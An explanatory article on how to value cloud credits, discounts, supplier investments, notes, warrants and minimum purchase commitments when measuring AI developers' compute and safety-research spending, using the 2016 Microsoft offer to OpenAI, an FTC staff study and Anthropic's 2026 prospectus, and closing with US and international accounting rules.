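# How to value cloud credits and discounted compute in AI developers' spending figures

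## What is in-kind compute, and why does its dollar value matter for safety spending?

In-kind compute is computing capacity that an AI developer receives in place of a cash payment or obtains without paying fully in cash. It is common among frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, because their suppliers are often also their shareholders. For example, Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The invoice price is then only one part of a larger deal. There are several ways to value the capacity in dollars, and they produce different figures for both the total and the part that goes to safety research.

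### Chips, clouds and chip-hours

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many calculations in parallel, as training and running a model both require. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), above all Nvidia's, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design their own AI chips. A cloud service rents out these chips over the internet, along with the data centre, networking, cooling and electricity they need. The natural unit for measuring this access is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip available to a user for one hour. A thousand chips for a day make 24,000 chip-hours. Chip-hours measure only access, so a chip that sits idle all night still adds to the count, and an hour on a chip from 2016 counts the same as an hour on a current one, even though the older chip can do far less calculation in that time.

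Compute is a frontier developer's largest cost. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), a Reuters story on the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion. Training accounts for much of this spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts serving customers at no more than 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, with at least $5.93 billion left for training, research and internal use.

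Safety compute, the chip-hours a developer uses for work it classes as safety, comes from the same pool. Researchers use some of it to train versions of a model with and without a proposed safety method and compare how they behave. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal activity to work out what it is computing, run the model over large amounts of text, record that activity and often train further models on the recordings. Evaluations also use compute, since testers may run a model through thousands of tasks to learn whether it can do something dangerous or misbehaves when it has the chance.

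Individual projects can be cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research problem that Anthropic gave to nine Claude agents in parallel. Over 800 cumulative hours, and with roughly $18,000 of compute, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap that the task asked them to close. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. Even this small dollar figure is ambiguous, because it could mean what a customer would pay to run Claude that long or what Anthropic pays its own suppliers, and those amounts differ.

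### The 2016 Microsoft offer to OpenAI

A small, early case shows the difficulty. In September 2016 OpenAI was a nine-month-old nonprofit laboratory that ran its experiments on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft wanted it as a customer for its own cloud, Azure. On 16 September Sam Altman sent Microsoft's terms to Elon Musk, his fellow co-founder of OpenAI. The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* transcribes them.

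Altman summarized the deal as "$60MM of compute for $10MM". In the term sheet below his summary, Microsoft offered "$60m worth of List Compute" over three years, meaning capacity that would cost $60 million at Microsoft's list price (the published price, before any negotiation). OpenAI would pay $10 million, or about 17 cents on the dollar. The $10 million was a spending commitment, a contractual minimum, so if OpenAI used less than $10 million worth, it would still owe the balance at the end. Had it used only half of the capacity on offer, it would have paid the same $10 million, and each chip-hour would have cost twice as much as with full use.

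Under the term sheet, Microsoft would receive cash, and OpenAI would also evaluate several Microsoft software products, give feedback on them and promote Azure to other developers as its preferred cloud. Musk objected strongly to the promotion, and Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. On 20 September Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, reported that Microsoft would now do the deal "for a full $50m", with no promotion and with either side free to leave at any time.

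That $50 million is probably the gap between the list value and the cash price, which is the size of the gift. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, instead took it in 2024 to be a payment by OpenAI. But in a late August email, which GeekWire quotes in a later article on the court filings, Altman had already told Musk that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation". Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work*, which draws on emails released at the trial, also describes OpenAI paying $10 million for $60 million of computing. The term sheet was non-binding and the email thread ends before anyone signs a contract, so the figures are better read as an offer than as a final bill.

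On those terms, OpenAI spent $10 million, and nobody spent $60 million. Microsoft spent whatever it cost to buy, house and power the machines, and the term sheet does not include that figure.

One could still argue that OpenAI received something *worth* $60 million, and that its budget should show as much. The trouble is that OpenAI would never have paid that price. When it wanted far more capacity in August 2017, Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the project needed about $300 million "at Azure list prices" and that OpenAI could fund some of it "but not that much". It also had a cheaper alternative. According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, among the filings that GeekWire read, OpenAI's existing deal with Amazon gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. At that rate Microsoft's $60 million package would have cost $12 million. Measured against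 the deal OpenAI already had, then, Microsoft's gift was nearer to $2 million than to $50 million. (This assumes that both companies counted at similar list prices and that Amazon would have renewed on the old terms, which is doubtful: Altman complained to Musk that Amazon had become difficult.)

Microsoft's cloud executives refused the larger request of 2017, which suggests that the capacity was not nearly free to provide. One of them, Jason Zander, wrote to Nadella that he could see the publicity value but would not "take a complete bath" for it.

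If OpenAI had used a tenth of the Microsoft capacity for safety research, it could have reported $1 million or $6 million of safety compute for the same experiments, and defended either number.

### Credits, discounts, tied investments and loans

People have described the 2016 offer as a discount, a donation or credits. These are different things, and a tied investment or a supplier loan is different again. The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical developer that needs chip-hours with a list price of $100 million.

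A developer that gets a 40% discount on compute with a list price of $100 million pays $60 million and owes nothing more. Cloud providers also offer discounts to customers who are not their AI partners. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US competition regulator, found that Google publicly advertised about 56% off certain GPU machines for customers who committed to three years. A large customer that can plan ahead therefore has little reason to pay list price. FTC staff also found that some discounts to AI partners were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, though they could not tell how those compared with the discounts other large customers negotiate privately.

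A cloud credit is a balance that can be spent only on one supplier's services. If a supplier grants a developer $40 million in credits towards $100 million of compute, the developer pays the same cash for the same chip-hours as it would with a 40% discount. But if it decides to buy elsewhere, it loses any unused credits, whereas it would lose nothing by leaving a discount unused. Credits are therefore worth at most their face amount to the developer, and less if it would have preferred another supplier or would not have bought so much compute.

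In a tied investment, the supplier invests cash in the developer, and the developer agrees to spend much of it on the supplier's cloud. Suppose the supplier buys $100 million of new shares and the developer spends the money on chip-hours at full list price. The invoice looks like an ordinary purchase, but the cash has returned to the supplier, and the developer has in effect exchanged shares for computing. FTC staff call this "circular spending" and conclude that the supplier is, to a significant extent, investing by providing computing.

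It also makes the invoice weaker evidence of price. If the two sides doubled both the investment and the price of the chip-hours, and left the number of shares unchanged, neither would be better or worse off before tax, but the developer's reported compute spending would double.

A supplier loan lets the developer use the capacity now and pay later. If the developer repays in full with interest at the market rate, it has made a delayed cash purchase. The in-kind element is whatever the supplier gives away by offering better terms than the market. If a developer that would otherwise borrow at 10% gets an interest-free loan of $100 million due in three years, the repayment is worth about $75 million today (100 divided by 1.1 three times), so the loan includes a discount of roughly $25 million. The supplier gives away more if it accepts a high risk that the developer won't repay.

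Real agreements mix these forms and are far larger than the 2016 offer. Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres total as much as $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

### Quantity, payment and worth

Much of the confusion over safety compute comes from mixing up how much compute a developer used, what it paid, and what the compute was worth.

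The amount of compute a developer uses is measured in chip-hours, not dollars. Anthropic published a usage figure of this kind in September 2026, when it reported that safety work received 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and 12% of the compute for the part of that research driven by AI systems (The Indian Express, *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, 2026). The draft prospectus gave no dollar amount for safety research. The term sheet for the 2016 offer, by contrast, gives dollar amounts but doesn't state how many chip-hours they would buy.

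The developer's payment includes cash and anything else it gave in return, such as shares, promotion or a promise to stay with the provider. Cash is easy to count, but the other terms can be worth more. In 2016, Musk told Teller that not appearing to be Microsoft's marketing tool was worth "way more than $50M" to him, so he valued the non-cash terms at more than the whole discount.

The value of the compute depends on what else someone could have done with it, and can be lower or higher than what the developer paid. Cheap capacity encourages waste. In FTC staff's summary of their study, an employee of one cloud company complains that steep discounts for a few large customers were "driving hoarding behavior" while GPUs were scarce. A developer that takes hours because they cost almost nothing probably doesn't value them at list price. But compute can be worth more than the developer paid when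 demand exceeds supply. Anthropic states in its filing that customer demand for its models has consistently exceeded the compute it has. Under those conditions, an hour of safety research may displace an hour that paying customers wanted.

Researchers who want to know whether safety work is keeping pace with the rest of AI development need to know how much compute it uses, because in spending figures a supplier's price cut would look like a cut in effort. Investors mainly need to know how much the developer paid. They have reason to ask what safety research costs, since Anthropic tells them in the draft prospectus that it competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled people, and that its returns are unclear.

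Anyone judging how much a developer is prepared to give up for safety needs to know what the compute is worth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read Anthropic's public prospectus with that in mind and, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs. He could learn little about that willingness from a low contract price, because a safety experiment run when capacity is scarce delays product work.

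If a law required a minimum amount of safety spending in dollars but did not specify how to price compute, a developer with discounted compute could comply by valuing the compute for its existing safety work at list price, without running any more experiments. Dollar amounts also make it harder for employees to hold their company to a promise. Employees can check a promised share of chip-hours against the records of which team used which machines, but to check a promised dollar amount they would need the supplier contract, which few of them will see.

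## What do compute suppliers and AI developers exchange in their deals?

Outsiders can now read parts of several supplier contracts. For its 2025 study, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over internal documents, and its staff described the terms they found. Anthropic published far more in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The filing's 33 exhibits include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

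Neither source gives unit prices. FTC staff often leave the company unnamed and black out figures. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its prices per chip pod (a block of linked chips), the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity units tied to Amazon's, and several prices at which debt converts into shares. Anthropic relied on a rule for information that a company treats as both confidential and not material, so its position is that investors don't need its chip prices.

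The documents still show what each side gives the other, and therefore where there could be a price concession. A supplier makes a price concession when it accepts less for its compute than it would from an unrelated customer on the same terms. It can charge the developer less per chip-hour, which shows on the compute invoice. It can also leave the invoice looking normal and instead overpay for the developer's shares, lend to it at a below-market rate, or give it shares in the supplier.

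### Investments tied to cloud spending

According to public reports that FTC staff collected, by January 2025 Microsoft had invested or committed to invest $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had done the same with $8 billion for Anthropic and Google with $2.55 billion. In return, the developers promised to buy cloud services. OpenAI's commitment was reported only as "billions", while Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google.

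The staff conclude that developers must spend "a large portion" of the investment with the investor. This seems to understate what Anthropic agreed to. It committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon, matching Amazon's first $4 billion investment, and to spend more with Google than Google had invested in total. The Amazon figure excludes anything Anthropic promised alongside Amazon's second $4 billion. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have had more years to spend the money than the suppliers had to pay it in.

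The documents suggest that the investments and cloud contracts were linked, although one supplier has said publicly that its own were separate and negotiated by different teams. FTC staff found that several of the companies may have seen the two as linked, and one supplier listed the cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. If the deals were separate, the contract price would be decent evidence of what the compute was worth to both sides. If they were linked, a supplier could pay $100 million for shares worth $80 million and sell the developer $100 million of compute at list price, in effect giving a $20 million discount that appears on no invoice.

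Developers give suppliers commercial rights and technical help as well as shares. FTC staff report that all three partnerships gave the supplier significant equity and some rights to revenue, and that OpenAI's profit payments to Microsoft were reportedly capped at $92 billion. OpenAI also used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider from 2019. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Several suppliers gained access to their partner's core technology, and developers gave feedback on the design of the suppliers' own AI chips. One participant estimated that this joint design work had improved the chips' performance for their price. A supplier might well discount compute in return for that kind of help, in which case at least part of the discount would be payment for it.

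The staff found that some partners got larger discounts than advertised ones, but it's hard to tell from this how large they were, because the report gives no partner's rate and the public figures it cites vary widely. Besides Google's 56%, the staff cite a negotiation guide that describes 6% as reasonable for a customer spending $1 million a year with Amazon. A 20% discount would be well above the 6% but far below the 56%.

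Compute suppliers provide some help that has no price to discount. Their engineers regularly gave developers technical support, which an ordinary customer might have to pay extra for. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, which had no market rental price because nobody else could rent it.

Suppliers also risk less than the size of these deals suggests. FTC staff quote a document in which one supplier reasons that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the machines to others or use them itself. The staff redacted how quickly the supplier expected to recover its investment. This reasoning is sound while chips are scarce, so promising capacity then carries little risk. It is much weaker in a slump, when the developer and the other possible customers would cut back together.

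### Was Microsoft's money mostly credits?

Public primary evidence doesn't settle whether most of Microsoft's $13 billion reached OpenAI as Azure credits, as is commonly claimed. In its quarterly report for September 2024, quoted by FTC staff, Microsoft said it had "made total funding commitments of $13 billion". A funding commitment can consist of cash, credits or both, and it includes money that Microsoft had promised but not yet paid. The FTC report doesn't split the sum either, and its passages on required spending and discounts never mention credits. The staff's account of circular spending doesn't settle the question, because cash that OpenAI had to spend on Azure would buy the same services as credits.

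OpenAI had also promised to spend billions with Microsoft, which weakly suggests that at least part of the funding was cash. A supplier has no need to oblige a developer to spend credits on its cloud, because they are worthless anywhere else. But the promise could also have covered money OpenAI earned itself or raised from others, so the evidence supports little more than the conclusion that the funding was partly credits, in an unknown proportion.

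The split between cash and credits would matter for valuation because the amount of compute that credits buy depends on the price at which the supplier deducts them. A hypothetical developer that gets 40% off list price as a cash customer could use $10 billion in cash to buy compute with a list price of $16.7 billion. If the supplier deducts credits at list price, $10 billion in credits buys only as much compute as that developer could get for $6 billion in cash. If the supplier deducts them at the discounted price, they buy as much compute as $10 billion in cash, though the developer still can't spend them on salaries. Recording $10 billion in credits as a $10 billion compute cost could therefore overstate the cost by two thirds.

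### Funding released at milestones

Amazon and Google release money to Anthropic in stages under their newer agreements. Amazon pays in tranches of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity, according to Mint. Google can make part of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue.

Press accounts disagree on how much Amazon has invested in Anthropic and how much more it has committed, although they all draw on the same filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports about $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion more committed. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports at least $13 billion invested and up to $20 billion to come. Mint gives the same figures as Daily Sabah but also mentions the $15 billion in tranches.

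Both pairs of figures, $13 billion with $20 billion and $18 billion with $15 billion, add up to $33 billion. Most likely, Amazon has already paid one $5 billion tranche of the $20 billion, which would raise the amount invested from $13 billion to $18 billion and leave $15 billion. The $8 billion that Amazon had invested or promised by late 2024 also fits, since it is $5 billion less than $13 billion. If so, adding up all of Mint's figures to get $48 billion counts $15 billion twice. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of the three articles confirms it.

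Google's figures fit together in a similar way. Daily Sabah reports a commitment of up to $40 billion, Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Hindustan Times reports that Google has invested about $23 billion, with $20 billion still to come. If Google paid $10 billion at the start and has since released $10 billion of the $30 billion, $20 billion remains. The other $3 billion or so of the $23 billion would be its older investments, which the FTC put at $2.55 billion.

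In exchange for this money Anthropic gives shares, or convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares on terms set in advance. A concession would therefore sit in the share price or the conversion terms. These can also work against the developer, and on a scale that dwarfs any plausible discount on compute. Amazon holds about $6.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes from agreements signed in 2023 and 2024, and Hindustan Times reports that they could convert into 1.84 billion shares. Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share on 18 November. At that price the shares would be worth about $153 billion. (Amazon's stake has a ceiling of 12%, which conversion in full would break, but Amazon can waive it.)

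The value of the conversion right on the day the two companies signed is a better measure of what Anthropic's early compute cost than that $153 billion, because in 2023 Amazon could have lost its money and neither side could know what the shares would sell for. An outsider can't calculate the right's value at signing without the conversion prices, which were withheld. Still, a developer that paid for compute with money from such notes may have spent little of its own cash that year while giving up very valuable shares.

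Anthropic's public offering makes later deals easier to judge. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock alongside the offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Alphabet had the option to buy at the public offering price. When a supplier pays the same price per share as every other investor, any discount on compute or other concession has to be in the compute contract or the side terms.

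### Notes in place of rent

Broadcom, which works with Google on its AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), offers Anthropic credit in the ordinary sense of the word. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can cover those fees by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are in effect IOUs. Rijo quotes the clause that rules out any other use: "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash."

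The $42 billion is a limit on how much rent Anthropic can postpone, not money it could spend on salaries or another supplier's chips.

The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it in cash at the time, so the interest compounds. At 9% a year, or 2.25% a quarter, $100 million of postponed rent would grow to about $156 million after five years. At 13%, it would grow to about $190 million.

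As with any supplier loan, the size of the concession depends on the market rate. Suppose another lender would charge Anthropic 12%. A payment of $156 million due in five years is then worth about $86 million today, so Anthropic would be getting a discount of about 14% on its rent. If another lender would charge only 7%, the same payment is worth about $110 million today, and Anthropic is paying extra to postpone. The invoice for the quarter reads $100 million in both cases. (The rent itself might also be above or below the market, and the withheld pod prices prevent a check.)

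Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth and its inputs, describes another financing, in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to pay for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic. A separate equipment company borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt, which lowered the interest rate. The other $4.5 billion has no such backing, so its rate, adjusted for the length and security of the loans, would be a fair market benchmark for Broadcom's 9%.

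Broadcom's backing may itself be a concession. A guarantor takes on the risk that the borrower won't pay, and an unrelated guarantor would want a fee. If Broadcom charges little or nothing, and the equipment company passes on its interest savings by charging lower rent, Anthropic gets cheaper compute even if Broadcom never has to pay anything under the guarantee.

Anthropic gives up future cash and much of its freedom to change its plans in return for postponing its rent. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story published by CNA about the September draft of the prospectus, puts the Broadcom-related leases at $161.2 billion and reports that neither side can cancel them except after a default.

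### Shares from the supplier

AMD's deal with OpenAI lets the developer acquire shares in the supplier, whereas in the deals above any shares go from the developer to the supplier. In October 2025 AMD, which competes with Nvidia in GPUs, agreed to supply OpenAI with enough chips to draw six gigawatts of power, and gave it a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right in stages, as it deploys more of the chips and as AMD's share price passes set targets.

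If AMD's shares traded at $200, the full warrant would be worth about $32 billion. For OpenAI this works like a volume rebate, because the more chips it takes, the more shares it can buy for almost nothing. AMD can still invoice the chips at full price, and its other shareholders bear the cost because their share of the company shrinks. In return, AMD gets a very large order from OpenAI, but no OpenAI shares. It can also point to a leading developer that relies on its chips, which may persuade other buyers.

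The companies could not have known the size of that discount when they signed. The discount grows as AMD's share price rises, and part of the warrant never takes effect if the shares miss their targets. The order may also raise the share price. A developer that subtracts the warrant's value from its compute bill therefore has to choose a date on which to value it, and the result could differ by tens of billions of dollars from one year to the next.

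AMD's agreement with Anthropic reverses its arrangement with OpenAI, because here the supplier receives stock in the developer. According to CNA, AMD committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supplying computing capacity expected to exceed $20 billion. Anthropic is selling shares for cash, as it did to Amazon and Google. If AMD pays the going price for them, Anthropic receives no discount, whereas OpenAI's warrant is almost by definition a discount.

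### Minimum purchases

A spending commitment often accompanies the other forms, but it can also stand alone. In October 2025, as part of a new agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it step in before OpenAI could buy compute from another supplier. Part of the $250 billion may therefore have paid for OpenAI's freedom to use other suppliers. Dividing the full amount by the number of chip-hours would treat all of it as payment for compute.

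Anthropic's minimum spending commitments changed as it revised its prospectus. Between the September draft and the October filing, its commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $114.5 billion and its commitment to Microsoft from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion, while its commitment to Amazon stayed at $110 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the amended filing of 2 November listed $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

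Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can leave the Amazon and Microsoft contracts early only after a material breach by the supplier. In the September draft, the Google contract ended in July 2033, Amazon's in April 2036 and Microsoft's in May 2033. If those dates still hold, the minimums average about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and just under $7 billion for Microsoft. Actual payments will vary from year to year because, according to Sean, Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity.

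While Anthropic is below its minimum spend with a supplier, an extra experiment on that supplier's machines adds nothing to the final bill. Once Anthropic passes the minimum, the same experiment costs the full contract price.

Suppliers charge less for multiyear commitments because they can build data centres knowing that someone will pay for them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic told investors that $5 billion of capacity secured through short-term commitments was a main cause of its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and that this capacity cost significantly more than multiyear commitments.

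Most of the gap between short-term and long-term prices probably compensates the customer for taking on risk. By promising $110 billion until 2036, Anthropic accepts the risk that it will need less compute, or that chips will get much cheaper. The supplier is making a concession only if an unrelated customer that promised the same amount for the same period would have paid more. There may be no such customer for minimums this large, which makes this the hardest concession to measure.

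Some commitments in the headlines are maximums. CNA reports that Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, could lead to up to $84.5 billion of spending but are largely cancellable at 90 days' notice. By the October filing, the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Adding it to the $110 billion minimum for Amazon produces a total with no clear meaning.

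Commitment totals change quickly, and they are a poor guide to what a developer spends on compute in any one year because they add up spending promised over many years. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* found $895.4 billion of contractual obligations in the amendment of 2 November. That sum excludes an estimated $150 to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment. Eight days later, the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About 8% of this, $70.7 billion, was due within 12 months of the end of September.

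### Fees on resold models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's Claude models to their own cloud customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept roughly 16 cents of every dollar of these sales, according to a Reuters calculation in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

The rate may have risen since. In the first half of 2026, sales through the three clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue of $16.29 billion, or about $7.8 billion. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners grew by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the cloud companies had received all of that, they would have kept about 35 cents of every dollar of these sales. The true rate is lower by an unknown amount because the fees also cover other partners.

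The companies that agree on these resale fees are also the parties to the compute contract, so a supplier could discount chip-hours and recover the difference through a higher fee, or charge full price for compute and a lower fee. Anthropic records the fees under sales and marketing, so moving a dollar from one contract to the other would change its reported compute spending without changing what it pays the supplier overall.

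### The forms compared

| Form of exchange | Documented deal | What the developer gives up | Where a price concession could sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment tied to cloud spending | Microsoft with OpenAI; Amazon and Google with Anthropic, as of January 2025 | Shares or profit rights, part of its revenue, early access to models, some choice of supplier | Price per chip-hour; an overpayment for shares; free engineering support |
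| Funding released at milestones | Amazon: up to $15 billion still to come, tied to capacity. Google: $20 billion, tied to performance targets | Shares or convertible notes | Share price or conversion terms |
| Notes in place of rent | Broadcom with Anthropic: up to $42 billion at 9%, never in cash | Future cash, with interest that compounds every quarter | Interest below the market rate; the rent itself; guarantees for other lenders |
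| Shares from the supplier | AMD with OpenAI: warrant for up to 160 million shares at one cent each | A very large order for AMD's chips | Value of the warrant |
| Minimum purchases | OpenAI: $250 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic: $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon, $44.9 billion with Microsoft | Freedom to buy less or to leave | A lower price than an unrelated customer would get for the same minimum |
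| Fees on resold models | Amazon, Google and Microsoft with Anthropic | Part of each sale, about 16% in 2025 | A lower fee; a higher one can also cancel out a compute discount |

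## How is the same deal recorded in the developer's and the supplier's accounts?

No rule requires a developer and its supplier to record the same price for the same compute. US companies follow the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) maintains and divides into numbered topics, such as Topic 606 on revenue from customers. Companies in many other countries follow the international standards, IFRS. Under both systems, a developer's compute cost starts from the contract price, not the list price or the market rental price. The recorded cost differs from the contract price if the developer pays partly in shares, if the supplier gives something back, or if part of the payment counts as interest.

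### Compute paid for in shares

Under the US rules in ASC 718, a developer that pays for chip-hours with new shares instead of cash measures the cost by the fair value of the shares on the day the two sides agree the terms. Deloitte's *3.1 General Recognition Principles* reproduces the paragraph that requires the developer to record this cost as it receives the compute. The developer usually adds the same amount to equity, the owners' stake in the company. If it agrees today to pay for three years of compute in shares, it spreads their current value over the three years, even if the share price rises tenfold by the end.

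The international standard, IFRS 2, instead bases the cost on the value of the services a company receives from a supplier. Under paragraph 13, the company is presumed to be able to measure this value reliably, and it uses the value of its shares only if it can't. A developer that gives shares worth $80 million for compute that would rent for $95 million therefore records a cost of $80 million under US rules and $95 million under IFRS.

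If a developer gives a supplier shares worth more than the compute it receives, IFRS 2 treats the excess as payment for goods or services the developer can't identify. For example, if the shares were worth $120 million and the compute $95 million, the developer would record $95 million of compute and $25 million of unidentified goods or services under IFRS. In the US, it would record the full $120 million as the cost of compute.

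ASC 718, the share-payment rule, does not apply to shares that a company sells to an investor to raise money, and most supplier investments take that form on paper. The rule affects the compute cost only if accountants conclude that some of the shares paid for chip-hours.

### Credits, cash and other incentives

A supplier generally has to deduct the value of what it gives a customer from its revenue. This includes cash, shares, and credits that the customer can use against its bill, according to the passage of ASC 606 in Deloitte's *6.6 Consideration Payable to a Customer*. Deloitte explains that the rule stops suppliers from "grossing up" revenue with money they have paid to the customer. A supplier that grants $40 million in credits towards $100 million of compute therefore reports $60 million in revenue.

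The developer applies a matching rule, ASC 705-20. PwC describes it as largely a mirror of the supplier's rule: the customer generally subtracts what it receives from the purchase price. The developer in this example reports a compute cost of $60 million, exactly as it would with a 40% discount. A free credit therefore counts as spending in neither company's accounts. (Donated compute follows separate rules, which matter mainly for nonprofits.)

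Some incentives, such as a rebate once total purchases pass $1 billion, depend on reaching a milestone. Under PwC's guide, the customer spreads the rebate over its purchases as soon as it can estimate the amount and will probably earn it. The recorded price of a chip-hour can therefore fall before the supplier has paid any of it, and rise again if the developer lowers its forecast.

The main exception is a payment for something separate that the customer provides. RevenueHub's *Consideration Payable to a Customer* distinguishes this kind of regular purchase from a reduction of revenue. For example, FTC staff found that developers advise suppliers on chip design. If a supplier pays a developer $10 million for advice worth $6 million, it records $6 million as a purchase and deducts the other $4 million from its compute revenue. If it can't reasonably estimate the advice's value, it must deduct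 the full $10 million.

### One deal, two compute costs

Suppose a supplier pays $100 million for new shares in a developer that have a fair value of $120 million. On the same day, the developer agrees to buy 50 million chip-hours at $1.50 each, while unrelated customers pay $1.90. The developer will pay $75 million for compute that would cost those customers $95 million.

If the accountants treat the two contracts separately, the developer records a $100 million share sale and a $75 million compute cost. If they treat the contracts together, the developer gave up shares worth $20 million more than the cash it received. The natural explanation is that the extra shares paid for cheaper compute, so the compute cost is $75 million plus $20 million, or $95 million.

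The table gives the entries in millions of dollars. "Prepaid compute" is an asset that the developer uses up as it receives the chip-hours, and "advance payment" is the supplier's matching obligation to provide them.

| Entry | Contracts kept apart | Contracts read together |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, when it issues the shares | Cash +100; equity +100 | Cash +100; prepaid compute +20; equity +120 |
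| Developer, as it receives the compute | Cash −75; compute cost 75 | Cash −75; prepaid compute −20; compute cost 95 |
| Supplier, when it receives the shares | Shares +100; cash −100 | Shares +120; cash −100; advance payment +20 |
| Supplier, as it provides the compute | Cash +75; revenue 75 | Cash +75; advance payment −20; revenue 95 |

The supplier's entries in the last column follow the rule for non-cash consideration, which is payment in something other than money. Shares are the most common form, according to RevenueHub's *Noncash Consideration* (2021). Under ASC 606, the supplier measures them at fair value when the contract begins. If the shares later double in value, the supplier has an investment gain, and its compute revenue stays the same.

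Both readings leave the developer with $25 million more cash and $25 million more equity than it had before the deal. Under the combined reading, the developer records $20 million more raised from shareholders and $20 million more spent on compute, which cancel out. The choice of reading therefore matters for the compute cost, which differs by 27%, but not for total equity.

The supplier can also record some of the shares' value later. If it recorded them at $100 million and another investor then pays a price that values them at $120 million, it may book a $20 million gain. Over time, its total profit is the same as if it had recorded the shares at $120 million from the start, but the $20 million appears as an investment gain instead of cloud revenue. The developer makes no such correction, because a company doesn't revalue ordinary shares it has already issued. If its accountants account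 for the contracts separately, the $20 million never enters its compute cost.

The combined figure equals the market value here only because the extra share value happens to match the discount. If the shares were worth $110 million, the combined cost would be $85 million, and the remaining $10 million would be a real discount.

The adjustment can also go the other way. Suppose the supplier pays $100 million for shares worth only $80 million and charges $2.30 per chip-hour. Accounting for the two contracts separately gives a compute cost of $115 million. Accounting for them together again gives $95 million, because the supplier has in effect returned $20 million to the developer by overpaying for the shares. This is the case that should worry critics of circular deals, since separate accounting would inflate both the supplier's revenue and the developer's spending.

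### When must accountants combine the contracts?

ASC 606 contains a test for this, in paragraph 606-10-25-9. A supplier must treat contracts that it signs with the same customer at about the same time as one contract if any of these conditions holds:

- the two sides negotiated them as a package with a single commercial objective;
- the payment under one contract depends on the price or performance of the other;
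- the goods or services promised in them form a single obligation.

The test applies to contracts with customers, and a share purchase isn't a sale to a customer. But the supplier must still check whether it paid a fair price for the shares, because any overpayment counts as a payment to a customer and reduces the supplier's revenue.

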